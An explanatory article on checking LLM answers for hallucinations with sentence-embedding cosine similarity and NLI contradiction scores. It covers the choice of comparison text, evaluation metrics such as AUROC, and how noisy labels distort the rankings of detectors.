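# Semantic-Consistency Checks for Hallucinated Answers: Embedding Similarity and NLI Contradiction Scores

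## What a semantic-consistency check measures

A semantic-consistency check is a small program that compares a large language model's answer with another text and scores how well the two fit together in meaning. The other text can be the question, a reference answer that somebody has already verified, a source document or another answer to the same question. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write equally fluent sentences whether or not the content is right. A *hallucination* is an answer, or part of one, that is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. A poor score makes the answer suspect, and the software around the model can then withhold it, pass it to a person or try again.

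Semantic-consistency checks use two kinds of model. A sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the check computes how close the two lists are. A natural-language-inference (NLI) model estimates how likely it is that one text contradicts the other. Their main appeal is that they are much smaller than the model that wrote the answer. The obvious alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to decide whether the answer is correct or supported, which can be expensive. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran the generative model gpt-6-sol on 2,675 responses and their source texts for $10.97, at about two seconds per call. A "decision model" called pplx, which returns only a verdict and a probability, matched its balanced accuracy for nine cents. Price is therefore a weaker reason to use embeddings and NLI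 than it used to be, and what they measure matters more.

### False, or merely unsupported

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count an answer as a hallucination if it is factually wrong or if its source doesn't support it. In one of their examples, a model names Jeddah instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. In another, a passage describes how plastic pollution harms marine life, and the model, when asked about the harms, answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities. That may well be true, but nothing in the passage supports it.

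Either failure can occur without the other, as Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *HalluLens* with questions about the Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo, which is false by late 2024 but consistent with its training data. Another model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to that document. It answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the source. Bang and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for the Paris case and for inventions with no basis in the training data, and treat the Tokyo case as a separate problem of factuality. *HalluHard* (2026), a test set of multi-turn conversations, also defines hallucination purely as a lack of grounding.

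This narrower usage has some value for people who train models, because the remedies differ. A model can avoid inventing things by declining to answer, but that doesn't update its knowledge. For someone judging a check, the broad sense is more practical. The person who reads "Tokyo" has a wrong answer whatever its cause, and a check has access only to a couple of texts, not to the training data. Even *HalluHard* acknowledges that inconsistency with training data is hard to test for.

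### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence encoder is a neural network that takes a text of any length and outputs a vector of fixed length, called a sentence embedding. In the standard method, *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) start from BERT, a pretrained language network that outputs one vector for each word or word fragment, and average those vectors into one. They then train the network further so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

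The usual measure of "similar directions" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Let u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If w = (−4, 3) replaces v, the numerator is −12 + 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Doubling v to (8, 6) doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the cosine stays at 0.96; it depends only on direction. The cosine can range from −1 to 1.

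A high cosine tracks how related two sentences are in meaning. Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoder on sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 to 5 for relatedness. The average rank correlation between cosines and ratings was 0.55 for plain averaged BERT vectors and 0.75 for their basic trained version, which is a good result for relatedness. But the raters did not judge whether either sentence was true, and nothing in the training or the test rewards separating true sentences from false ones.

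### Natural language inference

NLI is a classification task on an ordered pair of texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI, one of the main training sets, by showing people a premise and having them write three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is true (entailment), one that must be false if the premise is true (contradiction), and one that is neither (neutral). All three classes are relative to the premise, so the true sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is a contradiction when the premise is "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

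People often disagree about which class a pair of sentences belongs to. Five people labelled each pair in the MultiNLI test data, and all five agreed on only 58% of them. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the two sentences describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. For the paper's own corpus, SNLI, writers treated both sentences as captions of the same photograph, which settles most such cases. The paper also includes an example of the problem with always assuming that two sentences describe the same event: a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg joining the US Supreme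 Court would then "contradict" one about somebody's sandwich lunch.

An NLI model outputs three raw scores, or *logits*, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. If the logits are 3 for contradiction, 1 for neutral and −1 for entailment, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 after rounding. The 0.87 is the *contradiction score*. The order of the classes varies between models. In the model that SentenceTransformers' *Natural Language Inference* page uses as its example, contradiction comes first, while Hugging Face's *deberta v3 base mnli* page lists entailment first. Code that takes the first number as the contradiction score will flag the best-supported answers if it is used with the Hugging Face model.

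### Encoding apart, reading together

The more fundamental difference between the two tools is that an embedding encoder processes each text separately, while the NLI models in these checks are typically *cross-encoders*, which process both texts together. The encoder has to summarise each text as a vector without information about which details will matter in the comparison, and only the finished vectors are compared. A cross-encoder can compare "Sydney" in one text directly with "Canberra" in the other.

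According to SentenceTransformers' *Cross-Encoders* documentation, reading two sentences jointly tends to be more accurate than embedding them separately, and slower at scale. Reimers and Gurevych calculate that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes nearly 50 million joint passes, or about 65 hours on a graphics processor of the time, while computing 10,000 embeddings takes about five seconds. But on arguments about topics absent from training, their encoder's correlation was about seven points lower than that of BERT reading both sentences jointly.

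Checking one answer against one text takes a single joint pass, so the 65 hours is not a concern there. Computation time becomes a problem again when a system samples many answers and compares each with every other. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, or 380 tests if the system checks entailment in both directions. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) argues for using embeddings in this setting. One batched pass encodes all the answers, and the resulting scores are continuous and symmetric, whereas NLI classifiers are trained on a coarse three-way choice. However, a symmetric score such as cosine similarity cannot represent entailment that holds in only one direction. For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the reverse does not hold.

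### Three answers about a capital

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" could be answered with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "Bananas are yellow". The reference answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." An NLI model needs full statements, so a check first has to merge the question and answer into one ("Sydney is the capital of Australia"). Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) trained a separate model for this step in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* The table gives the results to expect from the definitions, but a particular model may well give different ones.

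| Answer | Cosine with the question | NLI, question as premise | NLI, reference answer as premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | high | neutral | entailment |
| Sydney | high | neutral | contradiction |
| Bananas are yellow | low | neutral | neutral, perhaps contradiction |

The cosine with the question measures whether an answer is on topic. It should separate "Bananas are yellow" from the two cities, but it gives no basis for separating the cities from each other, since both are Australian and both are the kind of answer the question calls for. The wrong city might even score higher if "Sydney" appeared near "Australia" more often in the encoder's training data. The check therefore flags "Bananas are yellow", which is true, and passes the only false answer of the three.

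Using the question as an NLI premise does not obviously help. A question contains no claim about which city is the capital, so it neither entails nor contradicts either answer. NLI can distinguish the two answers once the premise contains the fact, as in the last column, but someone has to supply that fact. The bottom right cell is hedged because of the sandwich problem, in which a model that has learned to treat both sentences as descriptions of one scene may give an irrelevant sentence a high contradiction score.

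*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that artificial hallucinations, which experimenters make by swapping answers between questions, are trivial to detect with embeddings because they lie so far from the source text. Real hallucinations keep the topic, style and sentence structure of a good answer. A test set of swapped answers will therefore make a check that measures topical similarity look excellent and hide its weakness on real hallucinations.

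### Scoring the checks

Researchers compare checks by running them on answers that people have labelled and counting each check's mistakes. Here are ten answers to questions about capitals, with invented risk scores (higher means more suspect).

| Country and answer | Label | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil: Rio de Janeiro | hallucinated | 0.92 |
| Turkey: Istanbul | hallucinated | 0.81 |
| Kazakhstan: Astana | correct | 0.70 |
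| Canada: Toronto | hallucinated | 0.64 |
| Nigeria: Abuja | correct | 0.48 |
| Australia: Sydney | hallucinated | 0.35 |
| Japan: Tokyo | correct | 0.30 |
| New Zealand: Auckland | hallucinated | 0.20 |
| Kenya: Nairobi | correct | 0.15 |
| France: Paris | correct | 0.08 |

If the check flags every answer scoring above 0.6, it flags four answers, three of them hallucinated, so its *precision* is 3/4, or 0.75. It catches three of the five hallucinated answers, a *recall* of 0.6, and wrongly flags one of the five correct answers (Astana), a *false positive rate* of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 also flags Sydney, which is hallucinated, and Abuja, which is correct. Recall rises to 0.8, but the false positive rate doubles to 0.4 and precision falls to 0.67.

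AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The table contains 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Rio and Istanbul each score higher than all five correct answers, Toronto higher than four, Sydney higher than three and Auckland higher than two. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in 19 pairs, giving an AUROC of 19/25 = 0.76, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

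Half of the answers in the table are wrong, which makes precision higher than it would be if hallucinations were rarer. In a stream of 1,000 answers with 50 hallucinations, the same recall and false positive rate would produce 30 correct alarms and 190 false ones, a precision of about 14%. AUROC would be the same, so a check can have a respectable AUROC even when most of its alarms are false.

A single score can also hide which kind of error a judge makes. On the 2,675 responses from the test by Liu and colleagues, pplx and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hallucinated and of clean responses that a judge gets right) of just under 83%. Yet pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the clean responses, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. Which judge is better for a hospital or a search engine depends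 on which error does more harm there.

### Origins

The idea is older than large language models. Harabagiu and Hickl (2006), in *Methods for Using Textual Entailment in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested whether a question "entailed" each passage that a search-based system offered as its answer. Their classifier learned this loose sense of entailment from 5,000 question-answer pairs. For questions whose expected type of answer the system could identify, discarding the passages that failed raised accuracy from 32.0% to 44.1%. When the question was what Peter Minuit bought for the equivalent of $24, the filter discarded a top-ranked passage that was on topic but mentioned only "the whole island", in favour of one that named Manhattan. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, applied the test to machine-written news summaries, with the article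 as premise. They used a stricter rule that also counted neutral sentences as errors, because a summary should contain nothing that its source does not support. When they used NLI scores to choose among alternative summaries, the best model cut the share of incorrect first choices from 42.1% to 28.0% on validation data, but a weaker one, the only one they tried on the final test set, raised it from 26% to 29%. Chen and colleagues then used stronger models to check answers to questions, and found that the approach could reject a right answer when the passage lacked evidence for it. Asked who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*, a system correctly answered Ted Danson, but the NLI model rejected the answer because the passage never mentioned that Danson's character was the bad guy.

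## What the answer is compared with

Every semantic-consistency score depends on the *comparison text*, the text the check scores the answer against. For example, the NLI model that rejected Ted Danson might have accepted the same answer if it had been given a fuller passage. The table lists the four usual choices of comparison text. "Good fit" means high similarity or a high probability of entailment, and the third column assumes that the measure works.

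| Comparison text | What the check needs | What a good fit establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question or other input | Nothing extra | The answer is on topic, or a translation keeps the meaning | Whether an answer to a question is true |
| Source document | A document that covers the question | The document supports the answer | Whether the document is right |
| Other sampled answers | Several more runs of the model | The model answers the same way each time | Whether it repeats a mistake |
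| Reference answer | A verified answer to the same question | The answer agrees with the verified one | Whether any added details are true |

### The input, in translation and in question answering

The input is always available, and for some tasks it is the right text to compare the answer with. A translation should mean the same as its source sentence, so content that the source lacks is an error. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested this idea on 3,415 German-to-English translations with professional annotations. Of these, 323 were hallucinations, which in this dataset means severe errors detached from the source. In a typical case, a sentence praising the view from a window would be translated as praise for the staff.

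One detector of hallucinated translations computes the cosine between the embeddings of the source and the translation, using LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder trained to rank good translations above bad ones. Another, XNLI, uses a multilingual NLI model to multiply the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source, so a low probability in either direction produces a low score. LaBSE reached an AUROC of 0.917 and XNLI 0.909. The best earlier detector, which uses the probability that the translation model assigned to its own output, reached 0.830. COMET, a quality measure, reached 0.834, although it uses a human reference translation.

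These are good results for a fairly coarse kind of error. LaBSE did not flag most of the translation errors that were not detached from the source. XNLI also flagged many translations that merely left something out, because an incomplete translation does not entail its source. At the threshold where LaBSE catches 90% of the hallucinations, only about 26% of the translations it flags are hallucinations, even though the sample already consisted of suspicious translations picked from 1.8 million. The choice of encoder also matters, since cosine similarity with LASER, another multilingual encoder, reached only 0.794.

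A useful answer to a question has to add something the question doesn't contain, such as "Canberra". Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, a competition on detecting hallucinations, collected 4,000 model outputs, each with labels from five annotators. The outputs came from translation, paraphrasing and "definition modelling", where a system writes a definition of a word. Translations and paraphrases should keep the meaning of the input, but a definition, like an answer, has to add to it. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (2024), a competition entry, describes a field in each item that records whether the input, the reference output or both contain the meaning needed to judge the case.

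Another paper on the same data, *Zero-Shot Multi-task Hallucination Detection* (2024), therefore uses two criteria for hallucination. A translation or paraphrase is a hallucination if it isn't equivalent in meaning to the input, which an NLI model can test by checking entailment in both directions. A generated definition is a hallucination if it doesn't entail the reference definition, and this criterion also fits question answering.

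Comparing an answer with the question is still useful for finding answers that miss the point. RAGAS, a set of metrics for systems that answer from retrieved documents, includes one called answer relevance. *REANIMATOR* (2025) describes how a language model reads the answer and writes several questions it could be answering, and an encoder then measures how close those questions are to the original one. This avoids comparing a question with a statement, which differ in form even when the statement answers the question. But a false answer can get a perfect score. If the answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the obvious question to write is "What is the capital of Australia?", which matches the original. A survey of metrics, *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), lists "relevant yet possibly incorrect" among the limitations of answer relevance.

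### The source document

Many systems answer from documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. A consistency check can compare the answer with these passages without another search, and unlike the question, they may contain the correct answer.

Comparing an answer with a source can establish only whether the source supports it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat whether the answer is true as a separate matter. If the search returns a travel blog that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, even a flawless entailment model will accept "Sydney" and reject "Canberra".

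Whoever sets up the check has to decide how to treat answers that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In a general assistant, the strict rule that Falke and colleagues applied to summaries would reject many correct answers, including "Ted Danson". Flagging only contradictions avoids this, but it lets through any invented claim that the source doesn't cover.

### Other answers from the same model

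When there is no document to compare the answer with, a system can ask the model the same question several times. The answers will vary because language models choose their words partly at random. A model without the relevant knowledge will often invent something different each time, so disagreement between the answers is a warning sign. Generating the extra answers requires several more runs of the large model, which offsets some of the compute saved by a lightweight check.

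Agreement between samples is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may give that answer ten times out of ten. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats across samples. The paper reports that these errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger, and that four representative detection methods all have clear difficulty with them. It proposes adding a second model, which is reasonable because that model may not share the first one's mistake.

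### The reference answer

A reference answer is the most informative of the four texts because it contains the fact in dispute. The traditional way to use it is to compare its words with those of the answer being checked. *Exact match* gives credit only if the two answers are identical. *Token F1* gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). Neither accounts for paraphrase. For example, if the reference answer to a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon region is "40,000", the answer "tens of thousands" scores zero on both.

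That example comes from *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021), which replaced word overlap with a cross-encoder trained to rate the similarity of sentence pairs. The cross-encoder scores "tens of thousands" at 0.55, close to the human rating of 0.50. On pairs of answers with no words in common from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, its scores correlated at 0.56 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for the cosine between separate embeddings. The correlation between two human annotators was only 0.61.

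However, both answers in each of those SQuAD pairs were reference answers written by people, so the test contained no model errors. A second dataset paired reference answers with system predictions, which is closer to what a grader has to compare. There the correlation for pairs without shared words dropped to 0.31.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, argue that an answer should be judged by whether it could replace the reference, not by how similar the two are. The answer must keep all the relevant information and add nothing misleading or superfluous. It may therefore add a relevant detail to the reference, but may not drop one. For example, a system answered "rain" when asked what is typical of the weather in Southern California besides many sunny days, and the reference was "infrequent rain".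 Token F1 is 0.67, even though leaving out "infrequent" reverses the answer. Whether an answer can replace the reference also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question was which teachers are retiring, but not if it was about schools.

Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of this relation and used them to train BEM, a classifier that takes the question, the reference and the new answer as input. On their test data, BEM agreed with people in 89.7% of cases. Token F1 agreed in 76.0%, or 82.9% with a tuned threshold. BERTScore agreed in about 70%. It represents each word as a vector that reflects its context, then matches the words of one text with the most similar words of the other. A version of BEM that did not account for the direction of the comparison agreed in only 84.6% of cases, so the asymmetry matters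 in practice.

BEM was trained on answers that systems had copied out of a passage. Bulian and colleagues warn that it generally accepts answers with more specific details, such as a middle name or an exact date, and a generative model may have invented those. An entailment test makes the opposite mistake and rejects correct details that the reference leaves out. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) distinguishes two criteria that people often confuse. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. If the reference is just "Canberra", the answer "Canberra, which became the capital in 1913" fails the faithfulness test even if the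 date is correct.

In one study, a person labeled 900 answers from three models for factual correctness, using outside sources where the reference did not settle the matter. An NLI model then tested each answer with the reference as premise, and answers with an entailment probability below 0.5 were flagged. Of the test's 474 errors, 468 were correct answers it flagged and six were hallucinations it missed. The published shares imply about 499 correct answers in total, so the test caught nearly every hallucination but rejected roughly 94% of the correct answers.

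Whatever the measure, a reference answer can be used only in testing, because a live system that already had a verified answer to the user's question could simply return it. Dale and colleagues call measures that use reference translations "oracles" for this reason, and include them only for analysis. Valjakka and colleagues point out that the detectors in the benchmark studies they review do not take reference answers as input. Those studies use the references to decide which answers count as hallucinated, then measure how well a detector without access to the references can find those answers. Any errors in deciding which answers are hallucinated therefore affect the measured quality of the detector.

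### How grading errors change the ranking of detectors

Human labels are expensive, so researchers usually compute labels automatically. Valjakka and colleagues list rules from earlier studies, such as labelling an answer correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference's is above 0.9, or if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3 or 0.5. ROUGE-L is an F1 score like the one above, but it counts the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

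The Australian example shows how such a rule can go wrong. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". One of the answer's six words is in the reference, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and the score is 2/7, or about 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Now suppose the reference is the full sentence and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Five of the six words match, so the score is 0.83 and the false answer counts as correct.

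*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how this affects comparisons between detectors. The researchers labelled the same answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and again with an LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini), then computed the AUROC of six detectors under each set of labels. Perplexity and length-normalised entropy use the probabilities the model assigned to its words. eRank, Eigenscore and LogDet use its internal vectors. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries.

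| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, so a reader who looked only at the middle column would have picked a detector that does much worse. The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score, 0.852, gives a drop of 31%. The effect was much weaker for the other model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over three datasets, the perplexity detector for that model did slightly better with judge labels than with ROUGE-L labels.

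Part of the evidence for preferring the judge comes from 200 answers that three people labelled. The judge's agreement with their labels was 0.723, and ROUGE-L's was 0.142. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures show which method tends to be right in such cases, but are weak evidence of how often either is right on ordinary answers.

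Much of the distortion comes from answer length. In the same study, answers of more than 100 tokens (words or word fragments) consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not they were correct. Eigenscore's correlation with answer length on Mistral was 0.89. A detector that mainly tracks length will score well if the labels also depend on length. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised the measured AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

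Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when grading errors are harmful. If the errors are random with respect to the detector's score, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and favour nobody. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for this case, where p is the probability that a label is flipped:

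AUROC with noisy labels = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers and 10% of labels flipped, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.76 would appear to have 0.71, and one with 0.70 would appear to have 0.66, so their ranking would stay the same.

The ranking of detectors becomes unreliable if a detector and the labels share a bias. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. Each probability is at most 1, so the detector tends to flag longer answers. Labels based on ROUGE-L also penalise long answers, so the detector is scored as right when it flags long answers that are correct. Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling across four datasets, four models and eight detection methods, and found that the ranking of the detectors changed with the labels. Answer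 length alone was competitive as a detector when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when they came from LLM judges.

*The Illusion of Progress*, however, reports that with example answers in the prompt and labels from a judge, the average length of several sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. Length may therefore be a real sign of hallucination in some settings, perhaps because a model that lacks the answer tends to give longer answers. But labels that themselves penalise length can't be used to measure how strong that sign is.

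A method's inventor can also inflate its ranking by picking the most favourable labelling rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this could help. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of datasets when they averaged over several LLM judges, and on 44.4% when they hand-picked the rule.

LLM judges are the usual remedy for noisy overlap labels, and *CHORD* (2026), a paper on a new detector, uses one for this reason. But a judge still needs a definition of hallucination. *CHORD* counts a refusal to answer as acceptable, while *The Illusion of Progress* counts it as a hallucination. The wording of the instructions matters even for strong models. When Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a prompt that described reference faithfulness, it made 385 errors on their 900 answers, and 381 of these were correct answers that it rejected. With a prompt that described factual correctness,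 it made 123 errors, which included both rejecting correct answers and accepting incorrect ones.

### A test with two descriptions

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests embedding and NLI checks side by side, with poor results. The choice of comparison text and the source of the labels both affect those results, so they may not be evidence against such checks in general.

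The setting is *graph-based retrieval*, in which a system retrieves facts from a knowledge graph instead of passages of text. Each fact is a triple such as "Titanic, has genre, Romance". The questions come from MetaQA, a dataset about films, and Li and colleagues used only "one-hop" questions, which a single triple can answer. They put twenty triples into each prompt, always including the ones that link the question to its correct answer. They instructed two small models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to reply with only the names of the answers.

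Li and colleagues labeled each reply by comparing it with the reference, or gold, answer. They counted a reply as truthful if it matched exactly or had a token F1 of at least 0.3, and as hallucinated otherwise. A later passage, on training their own detector, mentions only exact match. Three of the baselines measure semantic consistency. BERTScore compares word vectors, embedding divergence combines several distances between sentence embeddings, and NLI contradiction uses the contradiction score of an entailment model.

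| Baseline | AUROC, Llama-2-7B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.637 | 0.487 |
| Embedding divergence | 0.691 | 0.490 |
| NLI contradiction | 0.574 | 0.504 |

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of what the model's reply is compared with, and the meaning of these numbers depends on which is correct. Li and colleagues write in the main text that all three baselines compare the reply with the gold answer, but in the appendix they write that the comparison is with the question. They are more specific in the appendix, where they give the NLI model's input format as the question followed by the answer and explicitly rule out using the gold answers for BERTScore.

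The results also support the appendix, although this is an inference and Li and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. The labels come from word overlap with the gold answer, so similarity to that same answer would measure nearly the same thing and ought to separate the two groups well. Under the exact-match rule, every truthful reply would be practically identical to its gold answer and would get close to the highest possible similarity. An AUROC of 0.49 is very hard to explain if replies were compared with the gold answer, but it is expected if they were compared with the question, because that comparison cannot separate "Romance" from "Comedy", just as it could not separate Canberra from Sydney.

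The argument is strongest for the two embedding measures, because NLI models need full statements and might do badly on bare names even with the gold answer as premise. BERTScore can also be a poor grader. In *The Illusion of Progress*, its scores against reference answers reached AUROCs of only 0.73 to 0.77 when an LLM judge supplied the labels, though those answers were free-form and the labels were not based on word overlap. The Llama-2 figures of 0.64 and 0.69 are harder to interpret than the Qwen ones. They are lower than a good comparison with the gold answer should give, but higher than a comparison with the question alone should give. Perhaps Llama-2's wrong replies differed from its right ones in form, for example in length, and the embeddings reflected this.

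Chance is unlikely to explain the Qwen results. The precision, recall and F1 values in those three rows all fit a sample of 500 replies with 31 hallucinations, although Li and colleagues describe evaluating on the full test set of nearly 10,000 questions. If the sample was that small, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the true values could be 0.55 or even 0.6, but hardly 0.9. The same counts imply that embedding divergence flagged 498 of the 500 replies at its chosen threshold, so its 97% recall on Qwen is not evidence that it can detect hallucinations.

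At least one number in the results is wrong. For NLI contradiction on Llama-2, the paper reports a precision of 0.151, a recall of 0.367 and an F1 of 0.257, but that precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.214. The recall is probably the misprint, because a value near 0.85 would fit both the printed F1 and the average F1 over the two classes. The AUROC does not depend on these three numbers.

Li and colleagues' own detector did far better, with AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.853, but it also relies on the reference answer. Its two main features measure how the model's attention and internal vectors relate to the triples on the shortest path between the question and the answer. The experiments used the reference answer to determine that path, so a live system would have to find the relevant triples another way. Alone, these two features reached an AUROC of 0.657 on Llama-2. Adding simple properties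 of the reply, such as its length and the number of commas, raised this to 0.833. Token F1 falls when a reply contains extra words, so some of that gain may come from predicting the labelling rule instead of the hallucinations.

The obvious text to compare answers with in this experiment was the set of twenty triples, which contained the correct answer by design and would be available in some form in a live system. Neither account of the three baselines describes them using the triples, so the low scores do not show how well embeddings or NLI perform when they compare an answer with its source. If the appendix is right, the scores show that comparing a short, on-topic answer with the question does little to establish whether the answer is true.

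## Cosine similarity between question and answer

Comparing an answer with its question requires only the two texts and an encoder, so developers have good reason to try it despite results like those on MetaQA. How much the comparison reveals depends on how the encoder builds its vectors and on its training objective.

### From two texts to one number

A *tokeniser* first splits each text into tokens. The encoder, a transformer network, then gives each token a vector that also depends on the tokens around it. *Pooling* reduces these vectors to one, usually by averaging them, as Sentence-BERT does, or by keeping only the vector of a special token that the tokeniser adds to each text.

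Suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 2), (3, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 1). Their average is (2, 1, 1), which has length √6. Dividing the average by its length normalises it, giving a vector of length 1 that points the same way. If the other text's average is (1, 2, 1), which also has length √6, the dot product of the two normalised vectors is (2 + 2 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.83. This is also their cosine similarity, because both vectors have length 1. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), a paper on machine-driven peer review, uses the dot product this way to search 7,772 reviews with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder with 384-entry vectors. Li and colleagues used the same encoder for embedding divergence.

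Averaging token vectors dilutes the effect of any single word. If one of n tokens changes, the average moves by only 1/n of the change in that token's vector. If each word is one token, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has six tokens, so "Sydney" contributes a sixth of the average. In a sixty-word answer, it would contribute a sixtieth. This is only a rough guide, because the transformer mixes information between tokens, so changing the city also slightly changes the vectors of "capital" and "is". Training could in principle make the encoder amplify such differences.

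### What contrastive training rewards

Most current sentence encoders learn by *contrastive training*. The training data are pairs of texts that belong together, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer. The encoder has to give each text a higher cosine with its partner than with other texts, which are often just the partners of other items in the same batch. For a question q with the partner a⁺, a common form of the loss is

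loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, a⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(q, aⱼ)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the partner and all the contrasting texts, and τ is a small constant, the temperature.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and "What is the capital of Australia?" has a cosine of 0.8 with "Canberra", 0.2 with an answer about income tax and 0.1 with one about football. The fraction in brackets is then above 0.9999 and the loss is almost zero, so the encoder learns almost nothing from this example. If the batch also contained "Sydney" with a cosine of 0.75, the fraction would fall to 0.73, the loss would rise to 0.31, and training would push "Sydney" away from the question. But a random batch seldom contains a wrong answer to the same question, so an encoder can reach a low training loss without learning which city is the capital.

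Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, describe the outcome of contrastive training by two properties, *alignment* and *uniformity*. Alignment means that paired texts lie close together, and uniformity means that the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere of length-1 vectors. They prove that the contrastive loss optimises both in the limit of very many contrasting texts. Uniformity somewhat favours placing "Canberra" and "Sydney" in different places, but it does not favour placing "Canberra" nearer to the question.

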